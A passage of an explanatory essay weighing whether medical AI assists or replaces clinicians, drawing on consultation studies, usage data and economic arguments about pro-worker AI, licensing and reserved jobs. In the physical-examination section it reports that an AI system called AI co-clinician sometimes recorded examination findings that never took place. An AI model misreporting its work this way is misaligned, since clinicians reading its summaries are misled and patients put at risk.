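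Two studies in 2026 used video calls instead, a format more familiar to doctors. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AI co-clinician in 20 scenarios, with junior doctors acting as patients. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a video version of AMIE in 100 scenarios with professional actors. AMIE divides the work between three programs. One talks to the patient, another tracks possible diagnoses and decides what to ask next, and a third monitors the video and audio for signs such as a cough.

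Doctors did better in the first study, and AI did better in the second. The table shows the share of available points each earned on checklists written for each case.

| | AI co-clinician | Doctors in that study | AMIE (Video) | Doctors in that study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 51% | 73% | 74% | 47% |
| Communication | 75% | 92% | 85% | 68% |
| Treatment | 69% | 88% | 79% | 67% |

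AI appeared to overtake doctors between May and August, but the studies used different cases, doctors and marking schemes, so nobody can say how much of the reversal came from better software. On all three measures, the doctors' scores differ between the studies by more than the AI's do. Shah and colleagues used three attending physicians at teaching hospitals, and the actors who marked them knew when they were talking to a doctor. Nagda and colleagues used ten doctors and a separate panel of markers.

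Nagda and colleagues also asked the doctors to turn their cameras off, because AMIE has no face. That removed a difference between the two arms, but it also took away much of what a doctor uses to put a patient at ease. The actors still tended to prefer the doctors for building rapport and partnership, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, Google's announcement (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026), says the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the doctors, which doesn't match Nagda and colleagues' paper. The actors saw no clear difference in empathy, while the panel of doctors who watched the recordings gave AMIE 82% and the doctors in the consultations 71%.

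Such ratings are also unreliable. In Shah and colleagues' study, two people acted out each of ten scenarios, and the researchers checked whether both actors ranked the doctors and AI systems in the same order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, they scored 0.88 for history-taking but −0.06 for who had best dealt with the patient's concerns.

### A test with real patients

The best evidence from real patients comes from a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients exchanged text messages with AMIE, the AI being tested, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in distress or danger. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

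The supervising doctors never had to stop AMIE's conversations with the 100 patients, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about three in 100. They interjected three times, once because AMIE had treated the date of a past operation as being in the future.

Clinicians who had read the material before the appointment found it helpful in 75% of 44 cases. In interviews, they compared it to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend the visit checking the patient's story instead of collecting it. AMIE assisted the clinicians in this way, even though it did the first interview by itself. The clinicians' own treatment plans were more practical and better value than those AMIE drew up for the researchers, perhaps because the clinicians had met the patient and knew what the clinic could offer.

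The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients would have told a nurse or doctor more. It also left out people with mental health complaints, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone who had only a phone to type on. In simulations by Tu and colleagues, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient's English was poor.

### Whether communication is the safe human skill

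These studies show that in a single consultation with a stranger, AI can ask the right questions and explain the answer about as well as a doctor, and sound as considerate. That weakens the argument that doctors will always be needed for conversation, whatever else AI learns to do. Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, told Kolata that he rehearses difficult conversations about dying patients with a chatbot because it is so good at finding the right words.

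The idea is more plausible for a relationship that lasts years. Joshua Steinberg, a family doctor in New York State, told Kolata that even if an AI had read all the medical literature, he would "still be the expert on my patients". A nine-minute call with an actor can't test that claim. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* comes closest to testing it, with 100 acted cases that ran over several visits, and Brodeur and colleagues describe AMIE's performance there as comparable to or better than that of doctors. But an actor has no shared history with the doctor. Many real patients have no such history either, because they see whoever is free. In Boston, the clinician at the urgent care visit was not always the patient's usual one.

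Google presents AI co-clinician as a member of a team. The Decoder describes the plan as "triadic care", in which AI helps patients while doctors keep clinical authority. Shah and colleagues conclude that this is the safest way to develop such systems. But their experiment doesn't test it, because the AI and the doctors worked separately and no doctor supervised the AI. The version of AMIE that can't give advice is a better test of supervision. In simulations that Brodeur and colleagues cite, it gave the supervising doctor better histories and draft plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other doctors did. The supervisor still makes the decision in that arrangement, but AI may take over the interview from the people who used to do it.

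### Physical examination and surgery

AI can't touch a patient, but on a video call it can tell the patient what to do. AI co-clinician asked one actor to demonstrate an inhaler and noticed that he hadn't shaken it and was holding it too far from his mouth. It then taught him to use it properly. It had another actor press below her ribs while breathing in, a standard test for an inflamed gallbladder.

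It also made mistakes that a doctor in the room wouldn't. It told one patient to follow its finger with her eyes, although it has no finger. More seriously, it sometimes reported findings from examinations that never took place, apparently because they fitted the expected diagnosis. Shah and colleagues regard this as a new safety risk. A doctor who read only the summary couldn't tell that the finding was invented.

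AMIE (Video) did better than the doctors at guiding examinations, scoring 72% against 39%, mainly because the doctors often only asked questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest this was because the doctors were used to examining people in person. The extra examinations may not have helped much, since the text version of AMIE, which couldn't see the patient, diagnosed these cases about as accurately as the video version. That may be because the researchers could use only signs that an actor can fake. An examination would matter more for a patient with a swollen liver or a heart murmur, and both can go unnoticed on a video call.

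Some examinations still need a person's hands, but not necessarily a doctor's. An assistant takes the photographs for the diabetes eye test, and a nurse could similarly examine the heart with a stethoscope that records sound if software could interpret the recording. Doctors are harder to replace in work that takes years of manual training, such as surgery. Even Emanuel and colleagues concede that robots can't yet perform surgery by themselves. In the robotic surgery that hospitals commonly offer, a surgeon controls the instruments.

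AI's limits in physical work are limits of ability, so they could disappear, but progress in language models is a poor guide to when. *The Delegation Divide* rates only software agents with "no body and no robotics", so its low scores for physical work partly follow from that definition.

### Ambiguous symptoms

The neurologist Lee Schwamm gave Kolata an example of what he thinks a chatbot can't handle. A patient says he woke up dizzy yesterday, his arm was dead and he had trouble speaking. "Dizzy" could mean that he was about to faint or that the room was spinning. A "dead" arm could be numb or weak, and people with a partly paralysed arm often call it numb. Schwamm can prick the arm with a pin to find out whether the patient feels it. A chatbot, he said, can use only the data it is given and "has no way to extract that information itself".

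That claim was already too strong when he made it. A chatbot can ask what the patient means by "dizzy", and Tu and colleagues had found AMIE as good as doctors at getting facts from patients through conversation. AMIE (Video) can also test for weakness. One of the study's illustrations shows it guiding an actor through the pronator drift test, in which the patient holds both arms out with the palms up and a weak arm tends to sink and turn inwards. It can't use a pin to test sensation, but it could ask the patient to touch both arms and compare how they feel.

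Seeing the result is harder for AI. In Google's own tests, AMIE (Video) scored 3% at recognising nystagmus, the rapid flicking of the eyes that doctors look for in dizzy patients, and 24% at recognising tremor. One marker noticed that an actor had moved the wrong knee, which AMIE missed. AI can therefore ask a patient like Schwamm's the right question and still misread the response.

The first decision in Schwamm's example is also easier than it looks. Sudden trouble with an arm and with speech is a standard warning of stroke, so the patient should go to hospital at once, whatever he means by "dizzy". AI co-clinician matched the doctors at deciding how urgently a patient needed care, but it earned only 67% of the available points for checking for warning signs, against the doctors' 87%. In a case of depression, it did not properly ask about self-harm. Schwamm's judgment matters most when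 the patient doesn't volunteer the alarming symptom, or when many people are dizzy and Schwamm has to decide who can safely go home.

Software already does some of this sorting in place of doctors. John Pandolfino, an acid reflux specialist at Northwestern University, built a chatbot that questions patients before they see him. Those with worrying answers see a doctor right away, and the others get a call from a nurse practitioner or physician assistant within a week. Some patients used to wait six months. Every patient still deals with a person, but Pandolfino sees fewer of them. He is now developing software to help less specialised doctors treat the harder cases, and he told Kolata that AI "will make people like me less and less valuable".

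### Writing notes

Doctors have few objections to losing their paperwork. Robert Califf, a cardiologist and former head of the FDA, told Kolata that AI is taking over "some of the scutwork", such as notes about visits. The software records the conversation and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. It assists the doctor, but it replaces the people some doctors already had for this work, either scribes who sit in on the visit and type or transcriptionists who type up a recording afterwards.

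Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends six minutes writing each note. If software drafts the notes and she needs two minutes to check each one, she saves 80 minutes a day. A colleague with a scribe may already spend only two minutes a note, so the software would save him no time, but it would save his employer the scribe's wages. A practice could dismiss its scribes and report only that its doctors are as productive as before and no more tired.

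The doctor who saves 80 minutes may not feel much relief either if her employer books four more patients into that time. More people would get care, but her day would be just as long. Trials should therefore record how many patients doctors see and when they get home, as well as minutes per note.

Scribes have little of the protection from automation that doctors have. In *The Delegation Divide*, typists, data entry clerks and coding clerks are among the workers with the largest share of tasks that AI could do completely. The models flagged legal accountability in only 11% of clerical work, a quarter of the share for professionals. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño think this is because clerical tasks are digital, have a clear goal and end when somebody else accepts the result. A scribe's work fits that description well, since the doctor has always signed the notes.

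A doctor's review is also more useful here than in most of the earlier cases. She was in the room, so if the draft describes an examination she didn't do, she can tell it's wrong without being more skilled than the software. In terms of the override formula, she can correct a large share of errors and has little reason to overturn correct sentences. This works only if she reads the draft. At the end of a long day she may sign a plausible note unread, and the next doctor will take its mistakes as fact.

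### What surveys of tasks measure

Surveys of workers can cover far more tasks than clinical trials. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, and had 52 AI experts rate what the technology could do. Both groups rated human involvement on a five-point scale, from H1, where AI does the task entirely by itself, to H5, where AI can't function without a person's continuous involvement.

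Workers welcomed automation for 46% of the tasks, mostly to free time for more valuable work. In 45% of occupations, the level they wanted most often was H3, defined as an equal partnership that outperforms either side alone. These answers show what workers want or expect, so they can't establish that assistive AI works best. Experiments are needed to test whether the partnership does outperform either side, and in many of the diagnostic experiments described earlier, it did no better than the AI alone.

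The survey covers only tasks that people can do on a computer, so it leaves out examining a patient or stitching a wound. Its respondents did not include patients or other people the work is for, and its experts were AI specialists rating other people's occupations. Shao and colleagues predict that interpersonal skills will become more important as AI handles information. This prediction depends on people's belief that interpersonal tasks need a person, and the researchers collected their data from January to May 2025, before Google's video studies.

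Records of how people use AI avoid some of these problems because they show what people do. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as automation if the user handed over a task and as augmentation if the user worked through it with Claude or learned from it. Automation made up about half of use on Claude's website and 77% of use by businesses that connect their own software to the model. On the website, the share of conversations in which people simply delegated a task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months.

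The categories describe the conversation, not who would otherwise have done the work, so these figures don't mean that AI replaced a worker 77% of the time. A conversation counts as automation if a doctor tells Claude to turn her remarks into a referral letter, even though Claude is assisting her and she reads and signs the letter. If a veterinary technician works out a diagnosis with Claude over ten messages, that counts as augmentation, though the two of them may have replaced a vet. Businesses' figure is also high partly because their programs send requests automatically, with nobody to discuss the answer. The overall split is a poor guide to clinics because computer and mathematical tasks were the largest group on the website, at 36%.

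### Whether patients accept AI alone

A task could stay with a person because patients prefer it, even if AI did it better and the law allowed it. In the Boston study, many patients were sceptical at first, but attitudes to AI improved after patients talked to AMIE and stayed better after they saw their clinician. In interviews, patients praised AMIE's plain language and said they felt less pressure than with a doctor. They were less sure that it would keep their information confidential, and they thought it suitable for ordinary complaints but not emergencies.

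This shows that patients will accept AI before they see a doctor, but not that they will accept it instead of one. Everyone in the study had an appointment booked. A doctor also watched the conversation and corrected any errors with the patient before the second survey, so some of the goodwill may have been towards the doctor rather than the AI. The volunteers were probably keener than most patients. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits in the period, and 100 patients completed a conversation, for which the researchers paid them $25 and later $50.

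Patients have accepted AI alone for narrower tasks. In the eye-screening trial described earlier, young people were far more likely to complete an examination if they could take the AI test on the spot. They may just have wanted to avoid another trip. Convenience could affect patients' choices more than their opinions about AI do.

Pandolfino's patients had a similar choice. He says most are glad to get started quickly, though a small minority feel he has shunted them to second-rate care. But choosing a chatbot over a six-month wait doesn't show that a patient prefers it to a doctor. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health at MIT, told Kolata that health systems already use AI to replace front-line staff for disadvantaged patients. If she is right, those patients' use of AI is poor evidence that they consented to it.

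In a fair test, researchers would offer patients a choice between AI and a doctor with the same wait and price, tell them how accurate each is, and record which they choose and whether they come back. They should do this separately for different problems, because some people may prefer software for the conversations that doctors consider most personal. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which patients were especially drawn to a chatbot for sensitive matters, and some trusted it more because it didn't judge them.

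## The economic argument for building AI that assists

Hospitals can buy only the AI that companies build, and some economists argue that companies have too much incentive to build AI that replaces workers and too little to build AI that assists them. These economists are mainly concerned about wages and inequality across the economy. Their argument fits medicine less well, because AI could take over tasks from some of the country's best-paid workers, whose salaries patients ultimately pay.

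### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI researchers have tried to imitate people ever since, and that their success could leave most workers unable to improve their position.

His argument is about bargaining power. An employer who needs a worker's knowledge has to pay for it. If a machine can do the same work, the employer has an alternative, and more of the income goes to the machine's owner. A government could tax the owners and share out the money, but people who depended on those payments would have little power to resist if the government stopped paying. A machine that lets people do something new makes them more useful, so they keep their bargaining power.

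Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less value. He imagines machines taking over all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health would have been no better, because automating bloodletting would not make it more effective.

He argues that companies build such machines anyway for several reasons. Researchers like to copy human skills because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine for a person than to redesign the work. US tax law favours capital over labour. In 2021, the top federal rates were 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Employers also don't bear the costs that job losses impose on workers' families and towns.

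The argument fits medical scribes, who have little protection from automation, better than it fits doctors. Brynjolfsson himself points out that mammogram-reading software can't do the 26 other tasks in a radiologist's job, and radiologists' pay has risen since 2016.

Assistive AI doesn't guarantee doctors bargaining power, since it can also reduce the number an employer needs. Brynjolfsson acknowledges in a note that it is harder to tell in practice than in theory whether a technology complements workers or substitutes for them. He therefore prefers broad training and tax incentives to rules about particular technologies.

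### Letting less-trained workers do expert work

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), the labour economist David Autor argues that AI could enable more people to do expert work. Expertise earns high pay when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers earned a median of $132,250 in 2022, nearly four times as much as crossing guards. Both jobs prevent collisions, but a controller needs years of training, while almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard.

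Autor argues that AI could guide people with some training through decisions that only doctors or lawyers now make. These workers would earn more, care would cost less, and doctors would lose some of what he calls their "monopoly power". He presents this as something society could achieve, not as a forecast.

His example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, which only doctors used to do. The number of nurse practitioners in the US nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000.

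This is good evidence that nurses can take on doctors' work on a large scale when they have the training and the law allows it. But nurse practitioners train for years, so it is weak evidence that AI can replace that training.

A trial that Warr describes tests the idea more directly, though with doctors. General cardiologists assessed complex cases of suspected inherited heart-muscle disease, which even specialists find difficult. With AI, they made fewer clinically significant errors, and specialist reviewers preferred their assessments. But 6.5% of the AI's responses contained serious hallucinations. The AI would correct itself if the cardiologist questioned it, for instance by asking whether the scan had shown a thickened ventricle. Someone with less training than a cardiologist might not know when to ask.

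The Kenyan trial did test AI with less-trained clinicians, and it improved their decisions on paper without a clear benefit to patients.

### Which tools raise the value of expertise

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that societies can steer technology towards uses that benefit workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) set out their latest proposals in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

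They sort technologies into five types. The pulse oximeter example in the table is theirs, and the other examples come from the cases described earlier.

| Type of technology | Clinical example | Good for workers, by their definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their present tasks | Software that drafts radiology reports | Unclear |
| Improves an existing machine | A new version of mammogram software | Unclear |
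| Automates a task | Software that reads retinal photographs | No |
| Creates new expert tasks | Insulin pumps whose records a specialist must interpret | Yes |
| Lets less expert workers do an expert task | The pulse oximeter | Unclear |

The pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood through the skin. Before it existed, one person drew blood, another analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician can take the reading in seconds. The technician becomes more valuable, but the others lose a task. By this classification, the kind of AI Autor hopes for isn't clearly pro-worker, because it exposes doctors to competition.

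Even the less-trained worker may not gain. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that makes aircraft maintenance so easy that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Airlines might hire more mechanics but would pay them less. Diagnostic AI could affect nurses similarly if they only have to hold the camera, because a clinic could hire someone cheaper to do that. The AI makes a nurse's training more valuable if she has to interpret its advice and decide what to do.

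The paper also argues that AI is better suited to assisting than to automating, because an automatic tool must be nearly flawless while an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes. It compares AI to a stethoscope. But a stethoscope doesn't suggest a diagnosis, so it can't mislead a doctor the way the older mammogram software seems to have done.

### Why employers might choose the wrong tool

Acemoglu and colleagues give a more specific reason why employers might automate too much. Some workers earn more than the least they would accept for the job, and economists call the extra pay a rent. An employer can capture the rent by replacing the worker, even with a less efficient machine.

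Suppose a doctor's hour costs a hospital $200, but she would work for $150 if more doctors competed for the job. The extra $50 is an economic rent. Software that does the same work for $170 saves the hospital $30, although it costs $20 more than the doctor would without the rent. Training or licensing more doctors would save the hospital more, by bringing the price of an hour down to $150. Where a restriction on the supply of doctors creates the rent, protecting doctors from AI because of that $20 difference keeps the price high for patients.

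The economist Joshua Gans objects to the idea of pro-worker AI. He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill tends to make that skill less valuable. Universal schooling reduced the premium for literacy, yet nobody calls schooling bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can predict which tools will create new tasks, and thinks economists should instead identify what the market fails to price.

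His objection is strong against a fund or regulator that tries to approve only pro-worker tools. It is weaker against correcting a specific distortion, such as a tax that makes a person cost more than an equally good machine, because that doesn't require anyone to predict how each tool will affect jobs.

### How one tool can both assist and replace

Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb had already replied to Brynjolfsson's argument. They argue that automating one person's task can raise the value of another person's skills, a possibility they call the "Turing Transformation". For example, an AI that diagnoses could take work from doctors while letting nurses treat patients they used to refer. On this view, AI's effect on inequality depends on whose tasks it automates.

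Suppose a clinic's doctors see 100 patients a day, and each patient costs $100 in staff time. With diagnostic AI, nurses can see 70 of those patients at $50 each, and doctors see the other 30. The staff cost falls from $10,000 to $6,500 a day. The clinic needs more nurses, but it would have to attract more than three times as many patients to keep all its doctors busy.

Software that helps nurses make diagnoses also replaces the doctors who would otherwise make them. A rule that allowed only assistive AI would permit this software, because a clinician still makes each decision, so the rule wouldn't protect the doctors' jobs. Requiring a doctor to make each diagnosis would protect those jobs, but it would also prevent nurses from taking on better work.

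Taxi driving went through a similar change. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. Ride-hailing apps had removed the need to know the streets, which helped passengers and people who wanted to become drivers but hurt existing drivers.

AI could also change the value of tasks other than diagnosis. In a book, Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb listed work that would remain after AI learned to interpret scans, such as choosing which scan to take and deciding when to overrule the software. They thought radiologists' future depended on whether radiologists, other specialists or people in some new job were best placed to do that work.

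### Co-pilots and co-workers

The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs use a model to compare AI that may only help a person (a co-pilot) with AI that may also do the work itself (a co-worker). Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, summarise the main prediction that the least knowledgeable people benefit from co-pilots and the most knowledgeable benefit mainly from co-workers. Ide and Talamàs also find that total output is higher when AI can be a co-worker.

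A hypothetical clinic shows how this can happen. A nurse can solve 60% of cases, an AI 80% and a doctor 90%. The AI can solve every case the nurse can, and the doctor can solve every case the AI can. Each case takes an hour, and each solved case earns $100. Anyone who is stuck can ask one helper, who needs 15 minutes to answer. The clinic has ten nurses, one doctor and enough computing power for 40 AI agents.

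If AI can only be a co-pilot, there is more computing power than the nurses can use, so its help is almost free. A nurse working with only the AI solves 80% of her cases and earns $80 an hour. If the doctor answers questions for all ten nurses, together they solve nine cases an hour, worth $900. But the doctor must pay each nurse at least the $80 an hour she could earn with the AI alone, and so keeps at most $100.

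If AI can also be a co-worker, an agent can earn $80 an hour by itself, so its time is no longer free. A nurse needs six minutes of help per case, which costs $8, and she earns $72. A doctor can now supervise 20 AI agents, because each has a question on only one case in five. In an hour, the agents solve 18 cases worth $1,800 and cost the doctor $1,600, so she keeps $200.

| Per hour | AI as co-pilot only | AI also as co-worker |
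|---|---|---|
| Each nurse earns | $80 | $72 |
| The doctor earns | $100 | $200 |
| AI owners earn | Almost nothing | $3,200 |
| Cases solved | 9 | 41 |

In this example, restricting AI to a co-pilot role gives each nurse $8 more an hour, but about 32 fewer patients get their problem solved. The size of that loss depends on the invented numbers. Other numbers would also tend to show a loss, because a clinic that may use AI as a co-worker can still use it as a co-pilot where that works better.

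The example assumes that there are enough patients and that an unsolved case does no harm. In a real clinic, an AI working alone could give a patient the wrong drug. A restriction could be justified until trials show how often that happens. The example also keeps the price at $100, so the AI's owners receive most of the gain. Competition between owners would lower the price and pass some of the gain to patients.

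The doctor in this example gains more from an AI co-worker than from a co-pilot because she knows more than the AI. If an AI knows more than most doctors, as it seems to in some tests on written cases, those doctors are in the nurses' position and gain from restricting AI to being a co-pilot. This may explain why medical bodies favor that restriction.

### Scarcity, safety and self-interest

Licensing protects patients from untrained practitioners, but it also raises doctors' pay by limiting how many people can compete with them. Autor cites an estimate that US healthcare prices rose by around 200% relative to household incomes over four decades, and he names the cost of expert staff as one contributor.

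How this scarcity affects patients depends on what happens to those who can't see a doctor. Suppose 1,000 people need a diagnosis. Doctors have time for 600 of them and are right 90% of the time, while nurses with AI are right 80% of the time.

| Arrangement | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 540 | 60 | 400 |
| Nurses with AI see everyone | 800 | 200 | 0 |
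| Doctors see 600, nurses with AI see the rest | 860 | 140 | 0 |

Replacing the doctors is better than having only doctors, unless a wrong diagnosis does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a right one does good. Keeping the doctors and adding the nurses is better still, and beats having only doctors unless the harm is more than four times the good. A law that lets only doctors diagnose would rule out both alternatives and leave 400 people without a diagnosis.

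But the answer depends heavily on the assumption that nurses with AI are right 80% of the time. If they were right only 60% of the time, adding them would do more harm than good whenever a wrong diagnosis did more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one did good. Only a trial with real patients can show how often they are right, so a health system that replaced its doctors before such a trial would not know whether its patients were safe.

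Doctors know more than most people about what can go wrong, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their warnings just because they have a stake in the outcome. But they have a record of resisting competition from other clinicians. The American Medical Association campaigns against laws that let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision. AI companies have the opposite interest and are just as likely to be biased.

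One way to judge a restriction on AI is by what evidence would lift it. The AMA's framework for AI agents does well by this standard because it ties clinical authority to evidence. A permanent ban on AI in some task would do badly, unless its supporters said openly that they wanted to protect jobs or that patients prefer a person.

### Payment, licensing, tax and research

Payment rules may be the quickest way to change which tools clinics use. Medicare's extra payment for computer-aided detection helped spread a tool that had no measurable benefit for patients. A payer that rewards assistance for its own sake can easily repeat that mistake. Paying only when a doctor reviews each case protects doctors' income, whether or not the review improves accuracy. It would be better to pay for tests that have done well in trials, whether a doctor or an AI reads them.

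Licensing rules determine whether nurses may act on an AI tool's advice. Acemoglu and colleagues include looser licensing among nine proposals to encourage pro-worker AI. Gans remarks that licensed workers may not consider this pro-worker: "just ask a doctor". Looser licensing would help nurses, and probably patients who can't get an appointment, but it would lower the premium doctors earn. Regulators could limit the risk by giving nurses authority for one task at a time, after a trial of that task.

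Liability law also discourages both AI that assists clinicians and AI that replaces them. Hinton told Warr that nobody sues a doctor for failing to use an available AI tool when a patient dies, but that a doctor who uses one can be liable if it leads to harm. This could change if courts came to treat using a proven tool as part of ordinary good care.

Taxes have less influence on the choice between workers and machines in medicine than in the economy as a whole. US employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or about $3,500 for a veterinary technician on $46,000. A clinic might therefore choose a machine that costs $3,000 more than the technician's salary and does the job no better. But most of the tax applies only to wages below a yearly cap, so for a radiologist on $520,000 it comes to less than 4% of salary. Many US hospitals are also non-profit and pay no income tax, so they gain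 little from tax breaks on equipment.

A tax on AI use would have even less effect. The AI in the Kenyan clinics cost about four cents per patient, so a 100% tax would add another four cents, too little to make anyone keep a clinician employed. Adding a dollar would require a 2,500% tax.

Public research money could pay for trials that companies have little reason to run. For example, the Swedish mammogram trial couldn't show what patients lose, if anything, when a hospital drops the second radiologist, and a company that sells the software as a way to save labour might not want to find out. Acemoglu and colleagues also want grants for useful tools that the market neglects. Gans's doubt about predicting a tool's effects applies to choosing which tools to fund, but much less to paying for fair comparisons between them.

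### Reserving some work for people

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a more direct protection for jobs in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (August 2026). He suggested that societies set aside some work as "Human Reserved", even if machines could do it. He compared this to a nature reserve, where people could build but choose not to.

According to ThePrint's *Bill Gates wants job reservation for humans in the AI era*, Gates wants to reserve some jobs because replacing some workers would cause severe economic disruption and because some jobs have a human quality that technology shouldn't replace. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports that some work might be reserved for people permanently and other work only temporarily, for instance to protect workers near the end of their careers. Gates said that even in an extreme version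 he could imagine reserving no more than 40% of jobs at first. In healthcare, he told Axios, "you wouldn't want to completely ban" AI, and protected workers could use it to do more.

The economic argument for building AI that assists rather than replaces is currently weak for doctors, because they are scarce and well paid. It is stronger for scribes, who are neither scarce nor well paid. Temporarily reserving scribes' work for people could give them time to retrain, though it would make care more expensive in the meantime.

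Gates illustrates the human ground with a robot telling a patient that he has an incurable disease. "There's no technical reason why it couldn't. Yet it shouldn't," he wrote, according to The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Calls For 'Human Reserved' Jobs*. Many patients would agree, but some people prefer a chatbot for sensitive matters, so giving patients the right to hear such news from a person would suit more of them than banning machines from delivering it. The right would matter most to poorer patients, whose hospitals have the strongest reason to save money on staff.

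Axios asks who would decide which jobs qualify for a reserve and how governments would stop companies from cheating. Medicine already has licensing boards that could do both, which makes a reserve easier to run there than in most industries. But doctors often sit on those boards, so they would be deciding which of their own tasks to protect from competition.

Reserving work for people also requires enough people to do it. Gates expects countries to differ on care for the elderly. Some may insist on human carers, he said in remarks reported by The National (2026), while Japan, which has too few young people to do the work, may welcome robots. Diagnosis raises the same problem in places with few doctors. If Kenya reserved diagnosis for doctors, most of Penda's patients would have nobody to diagnose them, since they now see clinical officers.
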